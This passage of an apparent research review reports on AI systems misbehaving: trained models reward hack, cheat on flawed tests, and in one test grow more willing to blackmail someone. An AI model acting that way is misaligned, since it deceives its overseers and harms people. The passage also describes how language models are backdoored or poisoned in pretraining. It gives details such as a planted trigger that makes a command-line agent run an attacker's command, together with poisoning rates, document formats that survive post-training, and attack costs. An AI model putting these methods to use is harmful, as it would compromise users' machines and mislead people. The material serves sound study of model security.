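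Whether a backdoor survives safety training probably also depends on the behaviour it triggers. Safety training uses harmful requests, so it directly changes how the model responds to them, but it includes nothing like answering a marker with gibberish. A backdoor against refusals survives only if the model responds differently to the same request when the trigger is present. Pretraining does little to teach that difference because, as Souly and colleagues note, a pretrained model is expected to continue a harmful request with harmful text anyway. The trigger helps predict the answer only once the model has learned to refuse.

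*Sleeper Agents* supplied the missing contrast by training on secure code for prompts that stated one year and flawed code for prompts that stated the next. Clarke and colleagues found that such a contrast can determine whether a model learns a backdoor at all, in language models and in an image classifier. Concentration is therefore a less convincing explanation, since a higher concentration of planted text does not provide the contrast. But a contrast doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will last. Sanderson and colleagues' data included refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and their backdoor still stopped working.

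They describe that backdoor as deactivated, not eliminated, and have some evidence for this. Reinforcement learning from preferences uses a separate reward model to score answers. Corrupting 5% of the reward model's data had little effect on a model with no backdoor, but it reactivated a backdoor planted by supervised fine-tuning. Some trace of that backdoor must therefore have remained in the weights. Zhang and colleagues did not run a similar test, so their refusal backdoor may have left a trace as well.

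The format of the planted text could also have mattered, because all of Zhang and colleagues' documents imitated conversations. This format worked well enough for gibberish and prompt leakage, but an experiment two years later suggests that it works poorly for more complicated behaviour.

### A backdoor in an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues (October 2026), follows a backdoor from pretraining to a finished agent that works in the command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a fixed command that would give an attacker control of the user's machine. The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted.

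Post-training used only clean data. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference training on roughly 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The researchers trained three models with different random seeds for each size, trigger and type of planted document.

They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary kind of text that certain users' requests already contain, so the attacker would not need to do anything after pretraining. The table shows averages after all post-training for the more effective of two types of planted document.

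| Parameters | Ordinary text, at least one success in 32 attempts | Ordinary text, single attempts | Rare string, at least one success in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for estimating the danger, but it makes the number much larger than a single-attempt success rate. If each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is

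1 − (1 − p)³²

In one of the 4-billion-parameter models with the rare-string trigger, 3.96% of single attempts succeeded. If all prompts had been equally vulnerable, 73% of them would have produced the command at least once. Only 20% did, so the successes came from a minority of prompts.

Post-training made the backdoor more visible instead of removing it. With the ordinary-text trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter models produced the command for 2.9% of prompts after pretraining and 55.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training and reinforcement learning changed the rate only slightly. Hu and colleagues explain that a model has to learn the conversation format before it can act on the trigger in a conversation. A study that tested these models straight after pretraining would have missed most of the effect. The timing experiments described earlier also tested before post-training,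 but they mostly overstated effects as a result.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports a comparable fine-tuning experiment, in which backdoors in agents survived further fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on one set of tasks and at 100% on another. Someone relying on this result would have correctly predicted that an agent backdoor planted in pretraining could survive clean training. The result would have been a poor guide to how strong the pretraining backdoor would be, because 25% to 50% of the data used to plant the fine-tuned backdoors was poisoned, and the clean training afterwards was much shorter and simpler than Hu and colleagues'.

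The two triggers differ in context as well as in how common they are. The ordinary text appeared in requests to set something up on a computer, where running code from elsewhere is a fairly natural step. The rare string appeared in material attached to unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed tasks involving downloads or installation. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from how well the command suited the request.

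The controls are also stronger for the rare string. Without the string, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts after post-training. Clean models never produced the command for either trigger, and poisoned models did not produce it on a standard set of command-line tasks. But no control tested the set-up requests without the ordinary-text trigger, so it isn't certain how much of the 92.7% depends on that trigger. Success was almost the same for examples of the trigger that were absent from the planted documents, so the models did not need to have seen the exact text.

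### Documents that state a rule

Hu and colleagues also compared two types of planted document. Some imitated conversations in which the agent sees the trigger and responds with the command, much like Zhang and colleagues' documents. Others were ordinary prose that stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. They took the idea for this second type from synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).

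In the 4-billion-parameter models, the backdoor with the ordinary-text trigger worked on 92.7% of prompts after training on documents that stated a rule, compared with 3.2% after training on imitated conversations. With the rare string as the trigger, it worked on 10.5% and 0.0% of prompts, respectively.

Hu and colleagues suggest that an imitated conversation teaches the model a pattern of response, which post-training can overwrite with thousands of conversations that contain better responses. A stated rule instead teaches the model something about the world. Clean post-training teaches the model to use its tools but includes no statement that the rule is false, so the model can still apply the rule when choosing a command. This would also explain why the conversation format matters less for stated rules, since a fact learned from prose is not tied to one format.

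The explanation is plausible, but it was not tested by looking inside the models for such a belief. The results also don't fully isolate the effect of stating a rule, because the documents that stated it covered a wider range of writing styles, and variety may itself help a model generalise. None of the imitated conversations used the format the agent would later be trained on, which put them at a disadvantage that real conversations might share.

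If the explanation is right, SDF resembles real contamination in a way that matters for persistence, because web pages mostly describe things and rarely contain transcripts of an agent at work. A fine-tuning study that uses only example conversations could therefore underestimate how long a behaviour learned from prose would last. Nobody has tested whether stating a rule would have preserved Zhang and colleagues' backdoor against refusals, which requires the model to compose an answer rather than reproduce a fixed command.

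### Why success rose with model size

Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of documents worked equally well at every model size, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models were much more vulnerable. These results are compatible because Souly and colleagues tested whether a model produced gibberish at the end of pretraining, while Hu and colleagues tested whether an agent ran a particular command after three further stages of training. A backdoor could be equally easy to plant in models of all sizes and still survive post-training better in large ones. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, although they did not test this separately.

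The amount of training per parameter differed too. Every model in Hu and colleagues' main experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, 59 for the middle one and 25 for the largest. The smallest trained on more than eight times its Chinchilla-optimal amount and the largest on slightly more than its own. If forgetting depends on tokens per parameter, as Bordt and colleagues' results suggest, the small models had much more training in which to forget what they had learned.

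Souly and colleagues, by contrast, gave larger models proportionally larger corpora. If the effects of extra parameters and extra clean text cancel out, the larger models in Hu and colleagues' experiment would also lose their advantage if their corpora grew in proportion. Zhang and colleagues also used 100 billion tokens at every size, so their finding that larger models leaked more of their prompts might likewise not hold when corpora grow with model size.

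Hu and colleagues trained a few models that come closer to testing this, using a Chinchilla-scale corpus for each size. At 250 documents, the backdoor had no effect after post-training in any model they tested, including one with 4 billion parameters. That many documents can make a model produce gibberish, but evidently aren't enough for this behaviour, at least once the model has become an agent.

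With 50,000 planted documents and the rare-string trigger, the backdoor's success rate after all post-training was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. The drop at 4 billion is an exception to Hu and colleagues' statement that success increased with size in every configuration. The 20.8% rate is also much higher than the 4.0% average for the three 1.7-billion-parameter models in the main experiment, even though those models had roughly ten times as many planted documents.

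Chance may explain much of this, because each of these results comes from a single training run. Even in the main experiment, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models with the ordinary-text trigger ranged from 24% to 84%. Judging by the training times Hu and colleagues report, repeating the 50,000-document runs with three more seeds at each size would take about 7,000 processor-hours and cost about $14,000 at $2 an hour.

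## False claims: what models learn from LLM-written documents and from the web

Ordinary text rarely interferes with a planted backdoor, but it often contradicts a false claim about the world. If someone plants pages asserting that cakes bake at 450°F, the corpus will still contain many recipes that give 350°F. An experiment on false claims therefore has to reproduce the number and timing of the planted documents, how much other text covers the subject, and whether that text agrees with the claim. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), the usual method for these experiments, leaves out most of that other text.

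### Building a world around a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues describe the standard pipeline in *Believe It or Not* (October 2025). It begins with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true. One of their claims is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The description has to specify the consequences, such as whether the Earth's year has a different length or something keeps it the same, because otherwise the documents might contradict each other.

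A language model then lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and proposes specific documents of each type. It writes each document in full, criticises the draft, and revises it to remove giveaways such as unfilled name placeholders and to make the support for the claim clearer. With a cheap model, 40,000 documents cost about $80.

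The last step is to train a rank-64 LoRA adapter on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Training on the synthetic documents alone makes a model bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. One model, which had learned a false account of how an ALS drug won approval, mentioned the drug in an answer about careers in healthcare policy. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues add an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short tag in front of each synthetic document, so that the model associates the subject with the tag. Adding the web pages lowers the contamination rate in these runs to about 50%, half the figure given earlier for the synthetic documents alone.

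### What a synthetic corpus leaves out

Web pages about a disputed subject come from many authors, some more careful than others, who link to, quote and argue with each other. In an SDF corpus, a single language model writes every document from the same description, so the documents all agree, and the experts they cite may appear nowhere else in the trained model's data. For a claim that human traders unconsciously set prices at Fibonacci ratios, the description included an economist, Elena Marconi, and an Oxford institute said to have analysed 14 million trades. When the researchers later asked the trained model to improve a trading algorithm, it cited both.

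To find out which properties of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues had a model revise a poor set of documents with a different aim each time. Making the documents more consistent with the description, or more direct in their support for the claim, strengthened the resulting belief considerably. Making them more realistic strengthened it much less. In another test, it made no difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or missing. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some measures, but it also made the documents more generic.

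To test the effect of variety, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many distinct prompts had produced them. Models trained on the least varied set, which only paraphrased the description, did about as well as the others on direct questions but much worse at applying the claim to related problems.

The artificial style of SDF documents is therefore probably a minor flaw in the proxy. A bigger flaw is that much of SDF's effect comes from documents that all support the claim directly and repeatedly, while false claims on the open web seldom get such support. A model would probably learn a claim less well from 40,000 web pages that mention it, some to debunk it and others in passing, than from 40,000 SDF documents. SDF most closely simulates a campaign that publishes many versions of one story on a subject few other people write about.

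The LLM-written documents also use words expressing surprise much more often than web text does. When the researchers asked trained models whether they held any surprising beliefs, the models often named the planted claim, a clue that real contamination might not leave.

### Three tests of belief

In this work, "belief" means that a model acts as if a claim were true and perhaps represents it internally as true. Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims, grouped by plausibility, usually with one claim per model.

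Their first test, generality, measures whether a model uses the claim in tasks that never state it. A model that has learned the false baking temperature might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true fact, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers. SDF models applied most of the claims consistently but were less consistent with the least plausible ones. Models edited with AlphaEdit, a method that rewrites individual associations in the weights, mostly failed this test.

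The second test is robustness. The researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text supporting the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. The warning lowered belief only slightly in SDF models, whereas models that had only received the claim in a persuasive prompt often gave it up. More reasoning also had little effect, and Qwen3-32B reversed its position partway through a chain of reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

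The third test examined internal representation. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones on general knowledge. In SDF models, the probes mostly labelled the planted claim true and the real fact false. In a stricter version, the researchers used a probe to look for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. The smaller model used here, Llama 3.1 8B, had learned both its 20 false and its 20 true claims from synthetic documents, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic training.

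| Type of claim | Example | Did the stricter probe detect the falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
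| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

If a probe detects a false claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be responding to some other quirk of the documents. One probe, for example, responded partly to whether a statement sounded hypothetical or ordinary.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* examined the internals of SDF models with another tool, a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a network's middle layers into words. The paper counted how often terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while a model produced a statement. In SDF versions of Qwen3-8B, few appeared for the false claim the model had learned, but more appeared for other false claims, so the models still registered falsehood to some extent. But they had become worse at telling real entities from invented ones, a side effect like the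 one Nutter and colleagues measured.

### Why the least plausible claims stay brittle

The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but then identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The documents probably changed how the model solves gravity problems but left intact much of what it had learned about physics in pretraining, and a request to look for errors draws on that older knowledge.

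False claims are much easier to plant in a model if it already gave them a higher probability. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, this probability predicted about 60% of the variation in most measures of belief. Egregious claims also needed more varied documents. When the researchers kept the number of updates the same but repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 once each, belief in one such claim fell from 80% to 50%, while belief in more plausible claims hardly changed.

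The ranking would probably be different in pretraining. SDF works best on claims about events after the model's cutoff, because the model has never read the true story. (The original model often favoured the false versions even before SDF, because the researchers had chosen surprising events and the false claim was that they hadn't happened.) In pretraining, a developer who crawls the web after a false report about Indonesia appears will also collect accurate reports, and the model will train on both. For a claim like the inverse cube law, the model sees overwhelming contrary evidence in both settings, but in SDF that evidence comes before the planted documents, while in pretraining it would keep coming after them.

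### Answers and decisions

Direct questions are the easiest way to check whether a model has learned a false claim, but they can give both false positives and false negatives. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They trained control models on the same number of true statements, placed in the same positions.

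The researchers then had the models use their knowledge to make decisions in a game. A board shows eight cities, and the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether a country's capital is among four of them. A fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. The table shows how often five of the models preferred the false capital when asked directly, and how often the rule picked it in the game.

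| Model | False capital preferred, direct question | False capital picked in game, after true statements | False capital picked in game, after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The game's design explains part of this gap, because the rule can correct one wrong answer out of seven. But even on a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side only 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for the control models. The false statements also caused errors other than choosing the false capital. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell from 88% to 62%, far more than its false picks rose.

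Direct questions can also miss an effect. With half as many statements, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, although that preference had nearly vanished. Those apparently unaffected cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which a correct choice changed to the false capital.

The training text may explain why these results seem to conflict with the success of SDF models at applying what they had learned. Tian and Rizoiu repeated short sentences built from templates, much like the least varied corpus in *Believe It or Not*. Models trained on that corpus also learned to answer direct questions about the claim but not to use it well. False claims on the web would fall between such repetitive text and more varied SDF documents, since people copy viral posts word for word but also retell them.

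A second experiment by Tian and Rizoiu used Facebook posts written by people during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts falsely reported that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for various offences, and had charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, three times each, and asked each trained model twelve questions about the fires. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to questions that didn't mention arson.

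The models often repeated the story without the number. When the researchers varied the figure and the wording separately, the misleading wording led models to claim arrests even when the posts gave the correct figure of 24. A study that checked only for the number 183 would have missed this. However, the exposure was unlike pretraining, because 100 short passages made up 1.76% of a run of just 256,000 tokens. Results also varied widely across the three runs on false posts, with 2, 5 and 8 assertions out of 12.

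### A belief that failed to shape later learning

Pretraining also influences what a model learns from later training. Jose and Stastny tested whether SDF can do the same. They studied reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by cheating instead of solving the problem. Models that learn to reward hack can start to misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case can keep the misbehavior from spreading. Jose and Stastny asked whether SDF on documents with the same message, before the model learned to reward hack, could also prevent this.

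They wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers because it exposes flaws in their tests. The documents totalled 200 million tokens, ten times as much text as the usual SDF set. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary documents and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter for Llama 3.3 70B. By the usual tests, the model adopted the belief. It described reward hacking favourably, kept doing so in debates, and judged its own cheating more leniently than the original model did.

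The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests contained errors that allowed cheating to be rewarded. Models trained without the documents reached misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36 across runs. Planting the belief through documents raised the scores to 0.37 to 0.55. A statement in the training prompt, by contrast, kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Some of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model more willing to blackmail someone in one test, but the result held when the researchers excluded that test.

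SDF influenced later learning when the documents introduced an idea that was new to the model. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as favouring consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their outcomes. After the same reinforcement learning, models that had trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Reward hacking alone did not have this effect on the original model.

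Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add an association at this scale but can't reliably override one that pretraining has already built. The experiment used one model, one set of coding problems and LoRA training, which is too narrow a basis for a general rule, but it gives a good reason not to treat belief tests as a forecast of how a model will develop. It also points to a difference in timing that adding more documents would not remove. A claim scattered through pretraining would be present while the model was forming its associations, whereas SDF has to change associations that have already formed. SDF could therefore understate how deeply steady contamination affects a model, even while the density of the claim in SDF documents overstates how readily a model repeats it.

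### Can models tell that a document is fabricated?

One argument against using synthetic documents is that capable models will distinguish them from genuine pages. Language models learn which kinds of text help to predict other text. Synthetic documents have a recognisable style, and nothing else in the corpus refers to the events they describe. A model might therefore learn less from them than from genuine pages, or store their contents as a kind of fiction. Simulated contamination would then understate the effect of real contamination.

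The main experimental support comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions about famous people whose names they had replaced with random strings. Separate definitions linked each string to a person, and each definition began with one of two random-string tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and definitions with the second tag never did.

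In a second stage, the model trained on new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions. Afterwards it answered questions about the new strings better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Since the tags had no meaning beforehand, the model must have learned their reliability in the first stage and then learned more from one source than the other. The effect was small, first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, and was stronger in larger models. On one test, definitions with a tag that the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable tag, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain.

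In SDF experiments, however, training changed a Llama model's beliefs even though most of the documents looked artificial to it. When Slocum and colleagues asked the original model to rate how artificial the documents looked, it rated most sets as highly synthetic. Teaching a model about SDF beforehand, using 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post on the technique, made no difference.

The researchers put a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Some versions also specified which details were untrue. The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Researchers now call this kind of result negation neglect. The model could identify the documents as false when asked, so it could recognise the warning but apparently didn't use that ability during training.

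One form of labelling did work. The researchers put the false account in a system prompt, told the model to pretend it was true, and trained it on conversations in that role. Without the prompt, the model no longer asserted the claim. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents worked less well.

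The two sets of experiments conflict less than they appear to. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, relying on the second tag would have made the answers harder to predict, so training favored discounting it. An SDF corpus creates no such pressure, because everything in it on the subject agrees. In real pretraining, a site that publishes nonsense will repeatedly contradict better sources, and a model could learn to discount its style or its name. SDF would then overstate the influence of unreliable sites, the opposite of what the fabrication argument predicts.

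But Llama 3.3 had already been through pretraining of this kind, and it still ignored plain warnings. This is evidence against a strong, general tendency to discount bad sources, at least in models of that generation. Being synthetic is also a weak sign of falsehood, now that developers routinely train on model-written text for ordinary purposes. The argument requires a model to detect the fabrication during training, or to retain the documents well enough to reevaluate them later. A much more capable model might be able to do either, and the experiments above can't rule this out because they mostly used models of 70 billion parameters or fewer.

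### False claims planted in pretraining

Besides the backdoors covered in the previous section, Zhang and colleagues' pretraining experiments included one attack that needed no trigger. They chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs for factual comparison, such as the areas of Texas and California. They then planted conversations in which a user asks for a comparison and the assistant always favours the same side, which for the factual pairs was always the wrong one.

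After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the poisoned models were consistently biased towards the planted answers on questions they hadn't seen. The 7-billion-parameter model output that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with made-up areas for both. A researcher would have expected this from SDF. The amount of text is also similar. Planted conversations made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, which is at least a million tokens for each of the 100 comparisons if divided evenly, and SDF beliefs begin to appear between 1 and 5 million tokens.

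Both experiments show that a model can absorb a false comparison and keep it through post-training, but they don't show that the resulting beliefs are equally deep. Zhang and colleagues counted a success when the model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the planted side than to one favouring the other. A model can pass that test without ever volunteering the falsehood, defending it or using it in an estimate. Their training runs were also short, so the models had probably seen less text supporting the true answers than a finished model would have.

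Medical misinformation had an effect at a much lower contamination rate. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in the Pile, an open corpus, with medical falsehoods. Models trained on the altered corpus gave more harmful answers. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions of adversarial prompts, with no change in performance on standard language benchmarks. This outcome is broader than belief in one claim, because a model might produce more bad medical advice without accepting any particular planted statement.

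*It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a press article, quotes the researchers' estimate that the same attack on the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. At 0.001% of the training data, the articles would total 20 million tokens, or 500 each. The SDF set that Slocum and colleagues used for a single claim happens to be the same size, and its price was similar. In SDF, that text makes up about 50% of the training data, 50,000 times its share in the imagined attack.

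The estimate assumes that an attacker must keep the rate constant as the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues' results for simple backdoors would suggest a smaller number of articles, but a backdoor doesn't have to compete with accurate text. For a false claim, the more relevant figure may be the planted share of all text on the subject:

s = p / (p + g)

Here p is the number of planted tokens about the subject and g is the number of genuine ones. Suppose all 20 million planted tokens are about one subject. If the corpus also has a billion genuine tokens about it, s is 2%. If it has only 5 million, s is 80%, even though the contamination rate for the whole corpus is the same. Coverage can be uneven even within medicine: according to the medical study's supplement, depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common medical concepts in the Pile, while names of specific medications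 were among the rarest. Most of the mentions came from research papers and abstracts.

Nobody has shown that s alone determines what a model believes. The formula also counts every genuine page as a contradiction, although many pages about a drug won't mention the disputed point. But it helps identify the real cases that an SDF result is most likely to fit. SDF sets s close to 100% because its training documents include no genuine text on the claim. In a real corpus, s could come near that for a claim about a little-known drug or a minor local event, but not for one about the boiling point of water.

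### The Pravda network and live search

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network could help test whether models learn false claims from the web, since it publishes false stories in bulk and its pages reach Common Crawl. Chatbots have repeated some of its claims, but that doesn't show they learned them in training, because a chatbot can also repeat a claim it finds through web search.

A chatbot with live search sends a query to a search engine, adds text from the resulting pages to its prompt, and writes an answer based on it. The weights don't change, so a false claim on one of those pages doesn't carry over to the next conversation unless the chatbot retrieves it again. Tian and Rizoiu recount that Amazon opened an inquiry in 2020 after its assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading websites. The fault lay in the choice of sources, so removing them would have fixed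 it, but deleting a web page doesn't remove a claim already stored in a model's weights during training.

The audit of four chatbots described at the start attributed most of the pro-Kremlin answers to data voids, topics on which few credible sources exist. A search on such a topic may return little except propaganda, which could explain the answers without any contamination of training data. Contamination is still possible, because a data void on the web is also a gap in the corpus, where s would be high and few documents would contradict a planted claim.

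To tell whether a chatbot got a claim from search results or from its training, an auditor can first switch search off. If the model still repeats the claim, it must be drawing on its weights, provided that the question didn't suggest the answer. To trace the claim to Pravda pages, the auditor also needs one that predates the end of the model's training data and that the model couldn't have learned from other outlets, since Pravda sites mostly republish stories from elsewhere. Even then, the auditor would want a comparable model trained without those pages, which only the developer could supply for a commercial chatbot.

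DFRLab counted roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, as many as there are documents in a standard SDF set, but the pages cover a great many claims while an SDF set covers only one. If the pages averaged 500 tokens and all survived filtering, they would supply 20 million tokens. That much text about a single claim would be enough to plant nearly any plausible claim in a finished 70-billion-parameter model. Divided among 1,000 stories, it would come to 40 pages and 20,000 tokens each, one fiftieth of the smallest amount at which SDF beliefs began to appear. Other outlets that carry the same story could still raise its total.

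## Dangerous knowledge: adding it, removing it and never having it

Dangerous knowledge, unlike a false claim, is accurate, so the rest of the corpus supports it. A model trained on ordinary virology textbooks already has much of the background for a paper on a hazardous virus, so it is hard to tell how much the hazardous documents themselves contribute. Researchers study this question with three different experiments, and people often treat the results as equivalent.

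One kind of experiment trains a finished model on hazardous material, which shows how easily someone with access to the weights could teach it the subject. This matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Unlearning trains a model to stop showing knowledge it already has, which tests whether a developer can repair an existing model. Filtering removes the material before pretraining. Comparing a filtered model with one pretrained on the full corpus shows what the material does in real pretraining.

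### Filtering before pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data with more science and instructions. One run took about 15,600 processor-hours, or roughly $31,000 at two dollars an hour, so researchers outside the large companies can afford a direct comparison at this size.

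To build the filter, the researchers used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on dual-use biology, meaning biology with both beneficial and harmful uses. The "strong" filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of mid-training documents. The "weak" filter worked the same way in pretraining, but in mid-training it dropped only the flagged documents that a small classifier also classified as hazardous, which were 5.0% of mid-training documents. Even the version of the filter that used the most compute used less than 1% as much as training did.

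The term list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The filtered models were therefore also trained without a good deal of harmless biology, so the comparison measures the effect of removing both the dangerous and the harmless material.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions. Experts wrote the questions to measure biothreat knowledge indirectly, by asking about related topics that are not themselves hazardous. Random guessing would score 25% on average.

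| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP-Bio | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Without the questions that models can answer by shortcut | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

In the second row, filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. General ability hardly changed. The weakly filtered model scored 44.7% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model. It did slightly better than the unfiltered model on three tests of common sense and reading.

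### Suppressed knowledge comes back

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains a LoRA correction to scramble a model's internal activity on hazardous text and preserve it on other text. Before any retraining, the two looked about equally effective. Circuit breaking lowered scores on multiple-choice questions somewhat more, and filtering did better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the other options.

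The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models on 24,453 papers on the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted relearning them throughout 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models safeguarded after pretraining could withstand. Training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biothreats quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Since that text could not have taught the answers, the circuit-broken model must still have had the knowledge.

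Unlearning a subject after pretraining is therefore a poor way to find out how a model would behave if it had never seen documents about it, because the model still has most of what it learned from them.

Filtered models can still learn the subject. The researchers concede that 300 million tokens is not much, about 0.05% of the original training. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good data, and note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make.

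Other comparisons also find that filtering lasts longer, but their estimates of how long vary. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning, the model needed 13 million tokens of retraining to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model. After filtering, it needed 85 to 92 million, depending on how strict the filter was.

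In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), by contrast, a filtered model of about a billion parameters caught up after only 100,000 tokens. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and counted a model as caught up once it predicted medical research papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a little practice with the style of research papers may have been enough to match it. Banaei and colleagues also found that training on some papers makes others more probable. Learning the style wouldn't supply the particular facts needed to answer WMDP questions.

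Glarou and Jaggi also tested suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary updates on filtered text, they made one update that lowered the probability of medical text. The billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, compared with 150,000 for a filtered model given a standard unlearning method after pretraining. The two methods differ in more than timing, but the result suggests that unlearning is weak partly because it is applied after pretraining.

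With the number of suppression updates held constant, the suppressed knowledge was hardest to restore by retraining when suppression began 60% of the way through pretraining, rather than earlier. In larger models, though, starting early did less damage to other abilities. The benefit may come from continuing ordinary pretraining around the suppression, so that the model builds its other abilities without relying on the suppressed knowledge.

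### When adding knowledge late works

Adding knowledge late seems to be a better proxy than suppressing it late. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of giving a model specialist knowledge. Their models had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. Some models trained on a subject throughout pretraining. Others trained on the general text first and on the subject only afterwards, through either LoRA or full fine-tuning, with general text mixed in.

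The researchers converted each model's prediction error into a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model needed to reach the same error. Adding a subject late gave about the same ratio as mixing it in from the start. LoRA continued to match early mixing closely in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

This is some of the best evidence that late training can stand in for pretraining, but it comes from a favourable case. The researchers tested the models as soon as training ended, so there was no time to forget, and they measured prediction error rather than whether the models could use the knowledge. They warn that the two methods might give different results with more specialist text or several passes over it.

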